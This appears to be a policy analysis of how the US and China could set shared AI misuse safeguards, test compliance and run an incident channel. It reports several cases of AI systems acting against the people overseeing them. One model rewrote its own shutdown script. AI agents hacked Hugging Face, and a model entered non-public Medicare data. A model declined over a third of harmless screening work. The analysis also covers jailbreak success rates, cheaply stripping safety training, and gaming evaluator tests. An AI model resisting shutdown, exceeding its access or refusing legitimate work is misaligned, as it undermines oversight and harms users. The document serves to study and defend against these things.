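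Raising the cutoff reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. *Conf-Guard* (2026) measured this for Llama Guard 3, an open-weight filter from Meta, on a small set of attacks spread over several messages. With a cutoff that refused 1% of harmless conversations, the filter missed about 99% of the attacks, and with one that refused 15%, it missed about 65%.

In the invented example, a company that refused every flagged request would turn away 10,000 harmless requests a day to stop 95 harmful ones. Attackers would also learn immediately that they had to try something else. It makes more sense to examine flagged requests more closely.

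People can't do all of this checking, because at five minutes per alarm it would take more than 100 full-time reviewers. If a slower, more accurate second filter kept 95% of the real alarms and only 1% of the false ones, about 90 real alarms and 100 false ones would remain, which two people could review in a day.

Counting alarms by account also helps. Suppose the requests come from a million accounts that send ten each, and all the harmful ones come from ten accounts belonging to attackers. If false alarms were random, some innocent account would get three or more in a single day only about once every eight days. All ten attackers would almost certainly reach three alarms on the first day.

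However, some users set off more false alarms than others. A virologist or a security tester may set off the filter every day just by doing their job. With access tiers, the company verifies such professionals and gives them a filter suited to their work. If they account for 8,000 of the 10,000 false alarms, only 2,000 remain among everyone else. About 4.5% of the alarms in that remaining group are then real, up from 0.9% across all users, provided no attacker gets verified. A reviewer therefore has better reason to suspect an unverified account that sets off repeated alarms.

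### Requiring methods or requiring results

A joint standard could require specific methods, such as a filter on every hosted frontier model, or specific results, such as a limit on the share of forbidden test requests that a model answers.

Rules about methods are easier to check, since an inspector can see whether a filter exists. But a company could comply by installing a poor filter, or a good one with the cutoff set so high that it rarely fires. Such rules also go out of date. An agreement that copied Anthropic's 2025 design would have required separate filters on requests and answers, but by January 2026 Anthropic was recommending a different design.

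A standard based on results suits two countries with different technology and law, because each company could use its own mix of safeguards without revealing how they work. Chinese law already requires many online services to link accounts to real identities, so a Chinese company might rely heavily on identity checks. A similar American law would meet strong privacy objections, so an American company might spend more on filters.

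The standard would also need to limit false refusals. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked three Claude models to screen biological sequences for hazards and recorded how often they declined to engage. Screening is legitimate work, so this was not a test of misuse, but it shows how much refusals vary even within one company:

| Model | Declined toxin sequences | Declined harmless sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
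| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

Under a standard based only on the toxin column, Sonnet 5 would rank first, even though it refused more than five times as much harmless work as Opus 4.8.

Measured results also depend on how the safeguards are tested. Anthropic found that Fable 5's safeguards blocked every offensive cyber task when testers did not try to evade them, SC Media reports. An automated attacker that could go back and try again after each block succeeded 5.4% of the time, compared with 56.6% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic acknowledged that most tasks in this harder test were simple and unlike real cyber work.

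Failures also differ in seriousness. Anthropic has drafted a 0-to-4 severity scale for cyber jailbreaks so that developers and governments can describe them in the same terms. The rating depends on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily attackers can find it. For example, a jailbreak that got a model to find the Log4Shell flaw would have been serious in December 2021, before anyone else could find the flaw. It would rate zero now, because every security scanner detects the flaw. The two governments could use such a scale to decide which failures need urgent repair, though they would probably rather write their own than adopt an American company's.

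A set of test questions can't measure every safeguard. To test monitoring, evaluators would have to run a mock project for days or weeks and record how long the company took to notice it. Until such tests are routine, a joint standard could specify the results required for models' answers and the methods required for identity checks and monitoring.

### Which models would have to comply

Without a capability threshold, a start-up with a small translation model would need the same safeguards as OpenAI. A filter may add only 1% to a large company's computing bill, but verification staff and months of attack testing take a much larger share of a small company's budget than of a large one's.

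Weak models also need less protection. A model that can do 2% of dangerous tasks gives useful help at most 2% of the time, even if it never refuses. A model that can do 80% would have to refuse at least 97.5% of harmful requests to be as safe. Developers already do this. For example, Anthropic gave Sonnet 5, which is much weaker than Mythos 5 at cyber tasks, safeguards similar to those on older models.

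The two governments could not adopt the companies' own thresholds as they stand, because these don't match. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic released Fable 5.1 within two days of each other in September 2026. OpenAI placed Astra at its "Critical" level for cyber, which a model can reach by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Anthropic placed Fable 5.1 in the lower of its two cyber tiers because it had not seen the model develop new kinds of attack, but it still added strong safeguards. A joint threshold would need the same test for every developer's models.

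The governments could use the same rule as in biology and require safeguards once a developer can no longer rule out that a model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI followed this rule with Astra. In August it could not rule out that the model had critical cyber abilities, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*. It tightened its safeguards, and by the September release it had concluded that Astra did have those abilities.

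Weak models would still have to refuse requests in the prohibited categories, since training a model to do so takes relatively few resources. Only models above the threshold would need to pass strict tests and be deployed with user verification and account monitoring.

### What a minimum could look like

The clauses below are an illustration, not a text that either government has proposed. The percentages are placeholders.

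1. **Prohibited help.** No hosted general-purpose model may give any user help in the agreed prohibited chemical, biological and cyber categories, whatever reason the user gives.
2. **Threshold.** Clauses 3 to 6 apply to models that score above an agreed level on a common test of dangerous abilities, and to models whose developers cannot rule out that they would.
3. **Test results.** Before release, an evaluator independent of the developer tests the complete service. It may answer no more than 1% of prohibited requests made plainly, and no more than 5% when the evaluator makes an agreed effort to get past the safeguards.
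4. **Legitimate use.** The service may refuse no more than 2% of a matching set of harmless requests.
5. **Verified access.** The developer opens sensitive work only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked under national rules, and protects their accounts against theft.
6. **Monitoring.** The developer reviews repeated alarms by account, closes accounts that seek prohibited help, and keeps the records for an agreed period.

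Clause 3 covers the complete service because ordinary users encounter all its safeguards together. Testing the model alone would penalize a company that relies on good filters, and a test of only the filters would miss the requests that the model itself refuses.

The negotiators would argue most about the percentages and the "agreed effort" in clause 3. If they chose Anthropic's automated cyber attacker as the test, Fable 5 would narrowly fail the 5% limit and Opus 4.8 would fail by a wide margin. Both might pass against a weaker attacker, so a government that wanted to protect its own companies could accept a strict percentage but push for an easy test.

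## Open-weight models

A developer could meet all six clauses in its hosted service and still publish the same model's weights. Anyone could then run the model without the filters, identity checks or account monitoring that the clauses require. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the strongest American ones are hosted, so how much a baseline could achieve depends largely on its rules for open weights.

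### What a download leaves behind

Of the five layers of safeguards on a hosted model, only trained refusal is part of the weights. The other four are software and staff at the company, so a downloaded copy has none of them. In Concordia AI's November assessment, DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 12% of the time with the provider's guardrails and 40% without them, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The test measured the model's own conduct, not misuse, but anyone who downloads the model gets the version without guardrails.

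Users can weaken a model's trained refusals by training it further. In 2023, Simon Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 for less than $200. Sometimes an attacker can skip this step, as with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which refused none of UK AISI's cyber tasks even without further training.

Developers also can't recall a model's weights after releasing them. Anthropic could shut off Fable 5 in June and bring it back with a new filter, but Moonshot can't replace the copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro that people already have.

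The same lack of control helps some defenders. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing open models. Clément Delangue, who runs the company, told the UN Security Council that his staff tried to use closed American models to defend it, but the models' safeguards blocked them, so they used an open model from China (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

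### The strongest open models in late 2026

Many Chinese developers of open-weight models first built on Meta's Llama, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*. Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper wrote in The Wire China that by June 2026, Chinese companies had made 41% of the models downloaded from Hugging Face, even though China blocks the site.

The newest Chinese flagship is MiniMax M4, with 2.74 trillion parameters. In MiniMax's own comparison, summarized in *MiniMax M4 출시* (2026), M4 led the open-weight models on 27 of 30 tests, and Kimi K3.1 Pro led on the other three. M4 was still well behind Anthropic's hosted Claude Fable 5.2, scoring 33.0 against 48.8 on one coding test and 44.0 against 73.3 on another. MiniMax had promised to release M4's weights but had not done so by December 4, so Kimi K3.1 Pro was probably still the strongest model anyone could download.

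American companies publish weights too, but OpenAI and Google offer their best models only as hosted services. Amazon released Ergo on December 1 as an American alternative to the Chinese models. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's coding test, compared with 85% for Claude Opus 5.5, and that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two other coding tests. The French company Mistral published the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October.

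These scores come from different tests, so they do not show which model trails by more. UK AISI estimates that the best open models lag the best closed models by four to seven months on cyberattacks. That estimate is more useful for judging a baseline because it measures the gap in time.

### What a two-country rule could hold back

An agreement would not affect weights that developers have already published or new models from third countries, so its effect depends on how far those models trail the latest Chinese and American releases.

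Suppose that Chinese open models keep trailing the best hosted models by six months and that the best open models from third countries trail by 14 months (an invented figure). Without an agreement, an attacker in December 2027 could download a model as capable as the best hosted one from June 2027. If American and Chinese developers had stopped publishing their most dangerous weights in December 2026, the attacker's best option would be a third-country model as capable as the best hosted one from October 2026.

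The agreement would therefore delay the attacker by eight months, the difference between the two lags. Defenders could use hosted models to find and repair flaws during that time, as the partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing do. The delay would disappear if third-country developers caught up with the Chinese ones, but it would grow every month if third-country developers released nothing stronger than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

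Old models also become somewhat more dangerous over time. Loke and Casper cite research in which people with small computing budgets improved open models and adapted them for harmful uses in biology and cyber. A developer in a third country could start from weights DeepSeek has already published, mostly under a license that permits almost any use.

Weights are useless without a computer that can run them. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, as is common, MiniMax M4 would take up about 1.4 terabytes of memory, which requires five to ten high-end data center chips. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that running the most capable models at full capacity can require millions of dollars in hardware. Most criminals would have to rent this hardware, which gives the companies that rent it out a chance to notice them.

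### Safeguards that survive a download

#### Leaving material out of the training data

A model that never learned something dangerous can't reveal it, however much a user weakens its refusals. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this idea in biology. The researchers, including Casper, removed text related to biological threats from the training data and trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They then tried to teach the models the missing material, as an attacker would.

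The models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such text. Safeguards that developers add after the main training had usually failed within a few dozen steps. The researchers saw no loss in the models' unrelated abilities.

However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information if they were given it, for example through a search tool. The models were also small, with about 1/400 as many parameters as MiniMax M4, and a larger model may be able to work out more from the data that remains after filtering.

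Other attempts to filter training data have been only partly successful. In 2025, Anthropic researchers removed weapons-related text from a model's training data, which cut its above-chance accuracy on harmful questions by about a third. Researchers have also shown that further training can restore part of what Evo 2's developers left out of the genetic model.

Filtering training data suits biology better than cyber. Text about dangerous viruses is fairly easy to separate from other biology text, but finding software flaws takes much the same skills as ordinary programming, so removing those skills would make a model worse at coding.

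#### Training that resists alteration

Some researchers have tried to make safeguards hard to remove by retraining. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) describes a method that trains a model to withstand simulated retraining attempts. The safeguards survived hundreds of steps of retraining. Later that year, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi et al., 2024) found that small changes to the attack could defeat this method and others like it. So far, no one has shown that such training stops a determined attacker, so a joint standard should not rely on it.

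#### Testing the worst case

Developers can test before release how dangerous an attacker could make a model. Before publishing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI retrained a copy to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The retrained copy still scored below o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" capability threshold. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than existing open models, but otherwise it added little to what they could already do. OpenAI went ahead with the release.

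DeepSeek has adopted a milder version of this test. Its risk policy, published on December 3, requires every model it plans to open to be tested without the hosted service's guardrails, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026). The tests cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Testing without guardrails shows what an ordinary user of the download would get, but OpenAI also retrained its model, which shows what a skilled attacker could get.

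Even a good worst-case test can only forecast how a model might be misused, because attackers get better tools and methods after the release. If the forecast is wrong, the developer can't take the weights back.

#### Publishing the weights later

A developer can offer a model as a hosted service first and publish the weights once outsiders have examined it. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-2 in 2019, releasing successively larger versions over nine months while it watched for misuse.

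Recent delays have been much shorter. Z.ai announced a two-week delay for GLM-5.3. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro about a month after launching the model, and UK AISI published its worrying results only after the weights were out. A fixed delay gives defenders some time, but making the release depend on the results of an outside test would be safer, provided the developer was willing to cancel the release if the results were bad.

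#### Withholding the weights above a threshold

DeepSeek's policy is the clearest attempt by a Chinese developer to say when it would keep a model's weights to itself. A model cleared for the hosted service needs separate approval before DeepSeek publishes the weights. For each area of risk, the company compares the new model with existing ones and places it in one of three tiers, which Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* sets out:

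| Tier | Ability in the area of risk | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight models | Pass the usual safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight models, but below the frontier | Red-line analysis, measures to reduce risk, committee approval |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Written evidence of a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and the red lines, committee approval |

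The red lines come from version 2.0 of the framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. The committee has at least seven members from DeepSeek's departments and can invite outside experts. 程 (2026) reports in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* that DeepSeek also promises a model card, a short document describing the model, with every general-purpose model it releases. If it kept this promise, it would publish more than most Chinese developers do.

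The tiers have the same weakness as uplift trials that compare a new model with Kimi K3, because each stronger open release by another company lets a more capable DeepSeek model count as L1. The strictest tier may also rarely apply, since Chinese models usually trail the frontier. Kimi K3.1 Pro would probably have been L2 in cyber on DeepSeek's scale, because it matched a hosted model from June that American companies had surpassed by October. Defining the tiers by fixed levels of ability would avoid both problems.

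It is also unclear whether the policy is still in effect. By December 4 it had disappeared from DeepSeek's website, and the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) had to rely on copies that others had saved. DeepSeek may be revising the policy or reconsidering it.

#### Duties on companies that host the models

The two governments could also regulate the companies that distribute open models or run them for customers. Both governments are well placed to do so because the distribution platform Hugging Face is based in the United States and its main Chinese counterpart, ModelScope, belongs to Alibaba. Most of the large cloud companies are also American or Chinese.

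A model-sharing site could refuse to host models that fail an agreed test. This would hinder casual users more than determined ones, since people can also share weights directly. In March 2023, for example, Meta's first LLaMA model spread through file-sharing networks within about a week of its limited release to researchers.

A company that runs an open model for customers could add the filters and account monitoring that a download lacks. China's 2023 measures already apply to companies that offer someone else's model to the public in China. No equivalent rule covers both countries, so this approach remains largely untested. It would work best for very large models such as M4 and worst for small ones that run on a single machine. It would also miss an attacker who rented computing power and installed the model without the cloud company knowing.

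### What each government gains from openness

The US government has encouraged open models under both parties. In a July 2024 report, the Biden administration acknowledged that users could modify open models without the developer's knowledge, but recommended no restrictions. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration said open models had "geostrategic value" and promised them a "supportive environment", as MacCarthy and Schonander note. American officials would rather have the world build on American open models than on Chinese ones, and they worry that the Chinese models will prevail.

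China has more at stake. Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy, says open releases benefit Beijing in several ways. They put Chinese technology into products around the world, create goodwill, and can bring customers to Chinese cloud companies. They help start-ups attract investors and staff. They also ease the shortage of advanced chips, because a company that publishes its weights doesn't have to supply the computing for every user. Cheap open models also undercut American companies' prices, which Beijing may enjoy as a response to US chip controls.

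Chinese officials see the danger too. TC260's Framework 2.0 warned that open models could spread misuse. In 2025, China's internet regulator urged open-model developers to look harder for security flaws, and a government-affiliated think tank tested 15 open coding models for misuse and other risks. On July 17, 2026, Xi told an AI conference in Shanghai to "encourage open source and openness" and, in the next of his four points, to "ensure security and controllability". Webster reads this as an unresolved tension, not a decision in favor of open weights.

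Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead Beijing to restrict releases, since the state already monitors the Chinese internet closely and open models have some political censorship built in. Webster thinks a cyber threat to China's own interests is more likely to prompt restrictions. In August, officials still had some reason to wait, because tests had found Chinese models well behind American ones in cyberattacks. The results for Kimi K3.1 Pro have weakened that reason.

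### Signs of restraint in China

The first report of possible limits came in July. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, described meetings between Chinese officials and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. *China Could Restrict Global Access to Alibaba and ByteDance AI Models* (2026) adds that the possible limits covered both open-source and closed models, might apply only to future models and might never be adopted. Shen (2026), in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reported the same day that analysts thought a change in regulation could be imminent.

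The draft export controls that two Chinese ministries published on October 16 were milder. They cover 23 AI technologies, including large language models, but offer automatic licenses for open-source releases. An account linked to China's state broadcaster said the controls would not restrict foreigners' use of Chinese models online. On October 22 the same account announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

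These controls mainly protect valuable technology, although the government also mentioned misuse. A government concerned only with misuse would treat open release as riskier than online access. Still, registration and licensing would let Beijing stop a release, and officials could require a safety test for a license without creating a new system.

Companies have gone further than regulators. MiniMax kept some of M4's abilities out of the public version, and Alibaba and Tencent have said they will reduce their advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Ma reports that Moonshot has also announced new restrictions against misuse. How well these steps work will depend on the method. If the companies suppress the abilities only after the main training, users may be able to restore them fairly cheaply.

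None of these companies has announced an end to open releases, and DeepSeek's policy begins by reaffirming them. The changes so far are delays, extra tests and somewhat weaker public versions.

### Should the talks cover open models?

MacCarthy and Schonander argue that the United States must not use the talks to press China to restrict open models. They say China would see this as a disguised attempt to hold back its AI industry, and that the US government places no such restrictions on American developers. They would prefer that the two countries work together on making open models secure, which they call an unsolved technical problem.

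China would have some reason to be suspicious of a ban on open frontier models, which would force Moonshot and DeepSeek to change how they do business while OpenAI and Anthropic could carry on much as before. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official whom MacCarthy and Schonander quote, wants safety agreements that would "likely place some constraints on China's development of AI" along with modest ones on American capabilities.

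On the other hand, a baseline that left out open models would do little to prevent cyber misuse. An attacker refused by every hosted model in both countries could still use Kimi K3.1 Pro and, a few months later, whatever replaced it. The baseline would only restrict access to the newest abilities until open models caught up, and stop people who can neither set up a downloaded model nor find a company that runs one without filters.

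Loke and Casper take a middle position and would start cooperation with open models. Researchers in either country can inspect published weights without trusting the developer. Loke and Casper propose a technical working group that would exchange concerns and best practices, and could later write shared standards for high-risk open models. They argue that both governments want open models to thrive, and that a disaster involving one such model would turn the public in both countries against all open models.

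A standard like this could, for example, allow a developer to publish any model that stays below a fixed level of dangerous ability when evaluators test it without filters and after an agreed effort to retrain it. It could then avoid mentioning openness as a danger in itself. The two governments could set the level at the ability of the best open model on the day they agree, since attackers already have most of what a lower limit would withhold.

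Developers could probably meet such a standard in biology by filtering their training data, and keep publishing better models for everything else. Meeting it in cyber would be harder, because a model that gets better at programming usually gets better at finding security flaws. The standard would eventually stop companies from publishing their best coding models, which would hurt Chinese developers more than American ones.

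## Checking compliance and reporting incidents

Publicly released AI models are much easier to check than weapons. American officials can download Kimi K3.1 Pro or open a DeepSeek account, send forbidden requests and see whether the models answer them, without visiting China or asking its permission. Arms control treaties, by contrast, usually need inspectors. Under New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons until February 2026, each country could inspect the other's sites up to 18 times a year, partly to count warheads that satellites could not detect.

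CAISI in the US has already tested Chinese models, and Concordia AI in Beijing has tested Claude and GPT models. An agreement could make such tests official, but it would have to address models that outsiders cannot access.

### What outside testing can show

Open-weight models are the easiest to test. The tester can download the same model as everyone else, repeat the test at any time and keep the questions private. With a hosted model, the tester can check the complete service, including its filters, but the developer receives every question. This gives the United States an advantage, because it can test most leading Chinese models on its own computers, while Chinese evaluators would have to send their chemistry and biology questions to OpenAI's or Anthropic's servers.

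Testers can't be sure which model a hosted service is running. If Moonshot secretly forwarded requests to Claude, as Anthropic alleges, anyone testing Kimi at the time might have measured Claude's safeguards instead.

A developer can also change a hosted service at any time, for example by loosening a filter that annoys customers. Frequent tests on unannounced days would make this risky. Suppose a service breaks the rules for 30 days in a year and evaluators test it on k days chosen at random. The chance that at least one test falls within the 30 days is about

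1 − (335/365)ᵏ

This is 64% with 12 tests a year and 99% with 52. Weekly tests are realistic because software can run most of them.

A developer that recognized evaluators' accounts could cheat by applying stricter filters to them, much as Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Evaluators should therefore use ordinary accounts, as the US Government Accountability Office did in its covert tests. But an account that sends hundreds of forbidden requests looks like an attacker's, and a developer with good monitoring will close it. The agreement would have to let evaluators open replacement accounts, and should count closing an account quickly in the developer's favor.

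### What it would miss

Chinese evaluators would need a VPN or an office in a third country to reach OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Even that might have been illegal under June's export order on Fable 5. American evaluators would have trouble opening accounts on services that require a Chinese phone number. The two governments would need to exempt each other's evaluators from these restrictions.

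A company may also serve a different version of its model at home than abroad. China's 2023 measures apply only within China, so a Chinese company could legally filter requests from Shanghai and answer the same requests from Jakarta. Evaluators would have to buy access in several countries, including the developer's own.

Some models, such as Mythos 5, are not available to the public anywhere, and companies use others only internally. A baseline for released models would not apply to the internal ones, so testers would not miss a violation by skipping them. Internal models could still cause harm if someone stole their weights.

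Exemptions for state users would be harder to police. A government could order a company to turn off the filters for its intelligence service or a contractor while the public version still passed every test. Outside testing can show how a model responds to ordinary customers. That is enough to check a rule about non-state actors only if the unrestricted version stays inside the government.

### Who would run the tests

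The simplest arrangement is for each country to test its own models and publish the results. This is the only practical way to test before release, since neither government is likely to give its rival an unreleased model. It would also fit the exchange of best practices that Bessent described in November. But a government that wants its companies to succeed may be tempted to test their models too leniently.

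Testing each other's models would remove that temptation but create the opposite one, as when Lutnick used CAISI's findings on DeepSeek to promote American AI. Developers would take a rival government's findings more seriously if they received them privately before publication. Security researchers commonly give a software company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. Hosted models may need less time, since Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with a new filter in under three weeks. Private notice about an open-weight model would mainly help before the developer published the weights.

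The two countries could also run the same protocol separately and compare results. Suppose each team sends a model 300 forbidden requests from the same categories. The American team gets 6 answers (2%) and the Chinese team gets 15 (5%). The combined rate, p, is 3.5%, and the standard error of the difference is

√(p(1 − p)(1/300 + 1/300)) ≈ 1.5 percentage points

A gap of 3 points is twice the standard error, so chance alone would produce one that large only about 5% of the time. The governments could agree in advance to jointly review the questions and the grading if the gap is any larger. With only 30 requests each, chance could easily produce a gap of 9 points, so the results of such a small test would give the governments little reason to accuse each other.

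#### The British and American example

The joint assessment of Kimi K3 shows how quickly two governments can test a foreign model. UK AISI and CAISI published it on July 23, 2026, a week after Moonshot launched the model and four days before the planned release of its weights. Moonshot would still have had time to delay that release if the results had been alarming. The institutes did not need to inspect the company, and both governments endorsed the same figures.

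The test was also limited in scope, as the institutes ran only some of their cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. Their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability came from one benchmark, so it was less certain than their estimates for other models. Switching off the American models' outer safeguards would normally require the developers' cooperation, which Chinese evaluators could not expect. Britain and the United States are close allies, so their cooperation is little evidence of whether China and the United States would trust each other's work.

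#### The network of AI institutes

Ten members, including the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan and Singapore, launched an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members compare testing methods and run joint exercises, one of which covered ten languages, including Mandarin. The network does not enforce rules or certify models.

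China was not a founding member of the network and does not appear to have joined since. In January 2025 it had no official counterpart to the American institute, although several Chinese institutions did similar work, according to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025). The next month, leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association to represent China in international discussions. The association could join a testing exercise as a guest without the network having to decide on membership.

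#### A neutral tester

A third party could run the tests instead. Singapore's institute is a plausible candidate because scientists from both countries worked on its 2026 consensus. However, Chinese officials might object that it belongs to the same network as CAISI.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons sends samples from an investigation to at least two approved national laboratories, so that it doesn't rely on any one of them. It has approved laboratories in both China and the United States, which must correctly identify chemicals in regular blind tests to stay approved. A neutral body could test AI evaluators in a similar way, by giving teams from both countries a harmless model with planted weaknesses and checking which weaknesses each team finds. This would be much cheaper than building a new international laboratory, and neither government would have to share its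 own test questions.

### What is known about the incident channel

Tests show how a model responds to an evaluator. The incident channel could cover events that tests don't reveal, such as a criminal using the model to attack hospitals.

Bessent proposed the channel to He Lifeng in New York. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks left out chip export controls and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal. Leaving out export controls probably helped, since neither side would have expected to agree on them. Both governments announced the channel within a week.

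The US and China seem to have agreed that a direct alert channel should exist without agreeing on how it would work. In early October, Bessent said he still planned to propose a notification process and thought China would accept it, according to *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026). His November speech included no start date and no details of how officials would handle an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*, 2026). EconoTimes reported that the threshold for an alert, the staffing and the follow-up were still undefined shortly before the Shenzhen meeting. AsiaOne's report of Bessent's interview after the meeting contains nothing about the channel.

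The channel has no means of enforcement or verification. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, therefore treats it as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals less likely to misread each other. A government could stay silent about an embarrassing incident without breaking any published rule. The two sides could still use the channel to help with compliance, for example by sending each other failed test results before publishing them.

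### Which incidents would qualify

Bessent told Axios that the talks had covered AI agents that escape control and non-state actors who use AI for cyber or biological threats. A working list would need to be more specific, because two officials could read "serious incident" very differently. For misuse, the threshold might look like this:

| Incident | When to send an alert | Reason |
|---|---|---|
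| Someone has used a model to make real progress toward a chemical or biological weapon, and police have not found everyone involved | Immediately | People and materials can cross borders |
| Malicious code written with AI is spreading by itself | Immediately | It may reach the other country within hours |
| Thieves have taken the weights of a model above the capability threshold | Immediately | The developer cannot restrict a stolen copy |
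| Criminals are using one country's model to attack hospitals or power companies in the other | Within a day | The developer can close the accounts and save the records |
| A jailbreak works on most requests in a prohibited category, with no known harm | Within a week, in confidence | The developer needs time to repair it |
| A model answers one forbidden request, and the developer closes the account | In a yearly summary | Such cases are too common for alerts |

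An alert could give the time, the type of incident, the systems affected and what the sender wants the other side to do. It should not have to name the attackers, since identifying them may take months. The receiver could have an hour to acknowledge the message and three days to report what it has done. Both sides would also need to agree that an alert is not an admission of responsibility, because otherwise their lawyers would advise against sending one.

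In July, OpenAI's own agents hacked Hugging Face. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) puts the number of agents at 700. Because there was no malicious user, the hack would not count as misuse, but it would probably qualify under Bessent's other category, agents that escape control. China would have had a direct interest in a warning, since many of the models people download from Hugging Face are Chinese and an intruder might have altered them.

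#### Companies know first

The Cold War precedent for a channel like this is the pair of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1987. Their staff work around the clock and exchange short, standardized messages, mostly routine notices under arms control agreements. In *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, Al-Sayed (2026) sees value in this format because governments must settle technical and organizational details before using it.

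Al-Sayed also points out that the comparison is flawed because a government knows when it has launched a missile, while AI companies usually learn of AI incidents before governments do. Al-Sayed argues that the channel would be pointless without regulation that makes companies accountable. In June 2026, for example, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal exercise. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the Australian government did not hear of it until September. A hotline could not have helped if American officials had also been unaware of the incident.

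California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical incidents, but generally to the state, which is not part of the US-China channel. China may be better prepared. RAND noted in early 2025 that all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting, and suggested that the United States could learn from them. A federal requirement to report the incidents in the table would probably improve the channel more than any new equipment.

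### Hotlines that worked and calls that went unanswered

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their first hotline in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. It carried text, which gave leaders time to translate and think. During the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, President Lyndon Johnson used it to tell Soviet leaders that American planes were flying to help a damaged US ship, so they would not think the United States was joining the war.

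AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes a scenario from Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in which one country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity and the other country mistakes the response for an attack. Jiang proposes a military hotline that a government could use to say that an operation was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation.

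The record of US-China hotlines is discouraging. Lim and Kok report that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after US planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In February 2023, Chinese officials refused American calls about a suspected spy balloon. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, whom AsiaOne cites, attributes such silences to China's hierarchy, in which nobody wants to talk to the Americans until the top leaders have chosen a response, and that can take days.

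Alerts that took days would be too slow for many cyberattacks. The thefts that Anthropic linked to ShinyHunters took about 34 hours. If a developer noticed such an attack as it began and used the full 24 hours that California allows for its most urgent reports, and American officials then took half a day to approve an alert, they would send the alert two hours after the attack ended.

But an alert about misuse doesn't always need an answer. During the balloon incident, American officials wanted an explanation from China's government, whereas a warning that a worm is spreading is useful as soon as a technician reads it. The two governments could let their national cyber emergency teams send and acknowledge such warnings without waiting for political approval, and involve ministers only when one state might suspect the other.

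Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, similarly argues that the two countries should agree on contact points, classes of incident and emergency procedures. Sun told Lim and Kok that the mechanism is based on shared vulnerabilities and doesn't require the countries to trust each other first. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, thinks the mechanism could easily be set up but doubts that the governments will use it effectively.

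Routine use would let staff confirm that the AI channel works before a crisis, as the regular flow of ordinary notices does at the nuclear centers. The channel could carry monthly test messages and the yearly summaries of minor cases. The 2015 US-China agreement on cybercrime included a hotline for problems with requests for help, but the cyber dialogue around it lapsed within a few years. If the AI channel depends on good relations, it is likely to be unavailable when relations are bad.

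### What the two countries can share safely

According to RAND, the United States helped its Cold War rival, the Soviet Union, to be safer by sharing technology for permissive action links, which are locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. It withheld the technology from Pakistan, partly because officials feared that better control would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness. A safety measure can increase danger if it makes its owner more willing to take risks.

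Many AI safety methods also make models more capable. Training on human ratings can teach a model to refuse to help make a nerve agent, but also to follow the Communist Party's ideology. Developers can use a test of cyberattack skills to train those skills. Research into how models work internally has occasionally inspired more efficient designs. RAND therefore considers it safer to discuss risk management, red lines and incident reporting than to cooperate on technical methods.

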